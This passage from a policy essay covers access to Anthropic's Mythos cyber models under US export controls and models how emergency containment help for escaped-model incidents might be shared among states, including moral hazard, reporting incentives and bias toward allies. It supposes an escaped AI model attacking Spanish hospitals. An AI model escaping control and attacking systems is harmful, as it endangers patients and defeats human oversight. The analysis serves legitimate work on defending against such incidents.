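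Countries outside Europe objected too. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted trusted partners to help design the controls rather than have them imposed. It also describes the White House as judging allies by how much they could help the United States win the AI race, which resembles the unrelated demands that helpers sometimes attach to aid.

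The EU had an alternative to Anthropic's Mythos. OpenAI offered the European Commission one of its models while Anthropic was still under pressure to share Mythos, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model as EU considers frontier*. By July the EU was using GPT-5.5-Cyber. Competition between suppliers can therefore make exclusion by one of them less harmful. It helps least when the same government has authority over both suppliers, and that summer the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its newer GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

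ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, about three months after Anthropic first agreed to give it access. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* attributes the delay to negotiations over what ENISA could do with the model and to the American controls. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1. ENISA had not received it and, according to an insider, neither had the British institute.

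### How access stands in December

Since October, Anthropic has run a broader scheme with three levels of access, which now includes Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the lowest level is open to individuals as well as organisations for work such as responding to incidents and analysing malicious software, and Anthropic aims to decide on those applications within two days. The highest level allows users to test attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfer networks. Anthropic reviews every application for that level with the US government and sets no deadline for a decision.

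Anthropic therefore decides who gets most kinds of access, while the government takes part in the most sensitive decisions and can bring back export controls. Access is much wider than in April, but Anthropic can still refuse applicants because of where they operate. The location factors it listed in October were the local legal environment, the risk that someone might divert the technology and the risk that a government might compel access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police, but it said it was working with the US government to admit more organisations abroad.

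### Why emergency help might follow the same lines

Mythos was a tool for prevention, and no catastrophe was under way when Anthropic and the US government restricted it. They might be more generous in an emergency, particularly with help for containment, which would also protect them. But the conditions that made access uneven would still apply.

Few companies and governments have the models, computing power and engineers needed to help in an emergency. If an attack spread across borders, they would need all three at home and have less to share. Even with no attack under way, the White House was already worried in April about its own share of Anthropic's computing power.

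Suppose an escaped model had begun attacking hospitals in Spain on 13 June, the day after the Commerce Department's order. American engineers could have flown to Madrid, but they would have needed a licence to let Spanish colleagues use Mythos 5, and Anthropic had switched it off for the Americans too. The controls lasted 18 days. They would also have hindered remote help, because the order treated online access by a foreigner as an export. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had for years held that remote use of software was not an export.

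Rival states would face further obstacles. Chinese engineers who asked for American help might have to reveal how their own systems work, and the Americans, by helping, would reveal what their best models can do. Anthropic's reasons for caution would also apply to many foreign response teams, because in a serious attack those teams might well belong to an army or an intelligence agency.

Scarce help can be shared very unevenly, as Covid-19 vaccines were. By mid-September 2021, health workers had given more than 5.7 billion doses worldwide, but only 2% of them in Africa, according to the World Health Organization's director-general. Africa has about 17% of the world's population, so it had received less than an eighth of an even share. Its young population made its need per person somewhat smaller, but not by enough to explain the gap. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing doses, had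 aimed to deliver about 2 billion in 2021 but did not pass 1 billion until January 2022, partly because India, a major supplier, held back exports during its own wave of infections.

Alliances and news coverage also affect who gets relief after natural disasters. Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg found in 2007 that the United States was less likely to send help when a disaster happened during the Olympic Games.

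### How bias changes incentives

Governments can foresee much of this bias. A close ally of the United States might count on full American help, while a government on bad terms with Washington might expect none. Moral hazard would then be concentrated among the favoured states.

In the base case, containment help covers 20% of the source state's own loss and cuts outside harm by 30%. A favoured state might also expect $50 billion in cash, which would raise the covered share of its loss to 30%. It would then accept a 0.57% yearly chance of an incident, and expected outside harm would return to $2.0 billion a year, the same as with no help.

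Excluding a state from emergency help avoids moral hazard, because a state that expects no help keeps its safety budget unchanged. But exclusion also removes the reward for reporting an incident, which in the base case is containment worth $100 billion. If help were available, a government would report an incident even if it expected admitting it to cost $30 billion more than hiding it. Without help, the government would keep quiet, and other countries would lose the first days in which they could have blocked the model. An excluded state might also be slow to notice an attack, because it lacks the AI tools that would reveal one.

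Access that a helper can withdraw creates a different problem. An ally that had cut its own safety budget because it was sure of American help would have been exposed during those 18 days in June. A legal ban on sending the necessary tools would count as a refusal, whatever the helpers wanted. In the base case, unexpectedly refusing a third of the calls is enough to cancel the benefit of containment help.

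### Comparing a safer and a riskier state

A second state makes the harm from bias easier to see. Suppose it has the same losses as the state in the base case, but its safety spending works only one-fifth as well, so k is 0.1 instead of 0.5. It might have few specialists, or a regulator that companies can ignore. Without help, it spends $16.1 billion a year on prevention. The table shows what the same containment help would do in each state.

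| | Safer state (k = 0.5) | Riskier state (k = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an incident without help | 0.40% | 2.00% |
| Yearly chance of an incident with help | 0.50% | 2.50% |
| Expected outside harm without help ($bn a year) | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| Expected outside harm with help ($bn a year) | 1.75 | 8.75 |
| Reduction ($bn a year) | 0.25 | 1.25 |

Both states relax their precautions to the same degree, and the help lowers expected outside harm by an eighth in each. That is $1.25 billion of the riskier state's $10 billion a year, and $0.25 billion of the safer state's $2 billion. If the helpers can promise only one team, giving it to the safer state therefore prevents $1.0 billion less harm a year. This difference is about 25 times the outside harm that the $10 billion cash promise adds through moral hazard in the base case.

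Helping the riskier state would prevent more outside harm even if the helpers' engineers were only half as effective there, as they might be in a badly run country. If they cut the state's own loss by 10% and outside harm by 15%, expected outside harm would fall by about $0.56 billion a year, more than twice the gain in the safer state. An incident in the riskier state might also do less damage abroad, especially if the country has no large AI companies. With fully effective help, the riskier state would remain the better choice as long as an incident there did more than $100 billion of damage abroad, a fifth of the base-case figure.

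The comparison probably understates the gain from helping a poor country, because few poor countries could afford to spend $16.1 billion a year. If the riskier state could spend only $2 billion, its yearly chance of an incident would be 8.2%, and expected outside harm would be about $41 billion. Promising to help with containment would not lead the government to spend less on prevention, since it would want to spend more than $2 billion even with the help. The help would therefore reduce expected outside harm by the full 30%, or about $12 billion a year.

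### Is help for allies better than no help?

Governments may find it much easier to fund a team that protects allies than one that might go anywhere. If a promise that favors allies is the only one they can make, it can still be worth making. Expected outside harm from the two states together is $12.0 billion a year if neither gets help. Helping only the safer state lowers it to $11.75 billion, helping only the riskier state lowers it to $10.75 billion, and helping both lowers it to $10.5 billion.

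The excluded state is no worse off in this comparison, since it would receive nothing either way. But the benefit would disappear if exclusion made that state less cooperative than if nobody had promised help. It might, for example, leave a warning channel because its rivals ran the rescue scheme. If late warnings then made its incidents just 2.5% more damaging abroad, the added $0.25 billion a year in damage would cancel the gain from helping the ally.

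Help that starts with allies could also extend to other states later. Project Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 in two months. That is quick for a new security programme but would be much too slow for a country with an escaped model on its networks, so the helpers would have to admit new members before an emergency.

Governments could also share a powerful model's results without sharing the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower when users receive only a specific product, such as a repair for a flaw, and cannot give the model instructions. In August the company began letting business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 on these terms. Governments could offer emergency repairs to rivals in the same way, though a rival might refuse to send its code to an American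 company for scanning.

Even this limited help would be valuable in the riskier state. If warnings and repairs cut that state's own loss by 5% and outside harm by 15%, expected outside harm would fall by about $1.05 billion a year, roughly four times the reduction from full containment help in the safer state.
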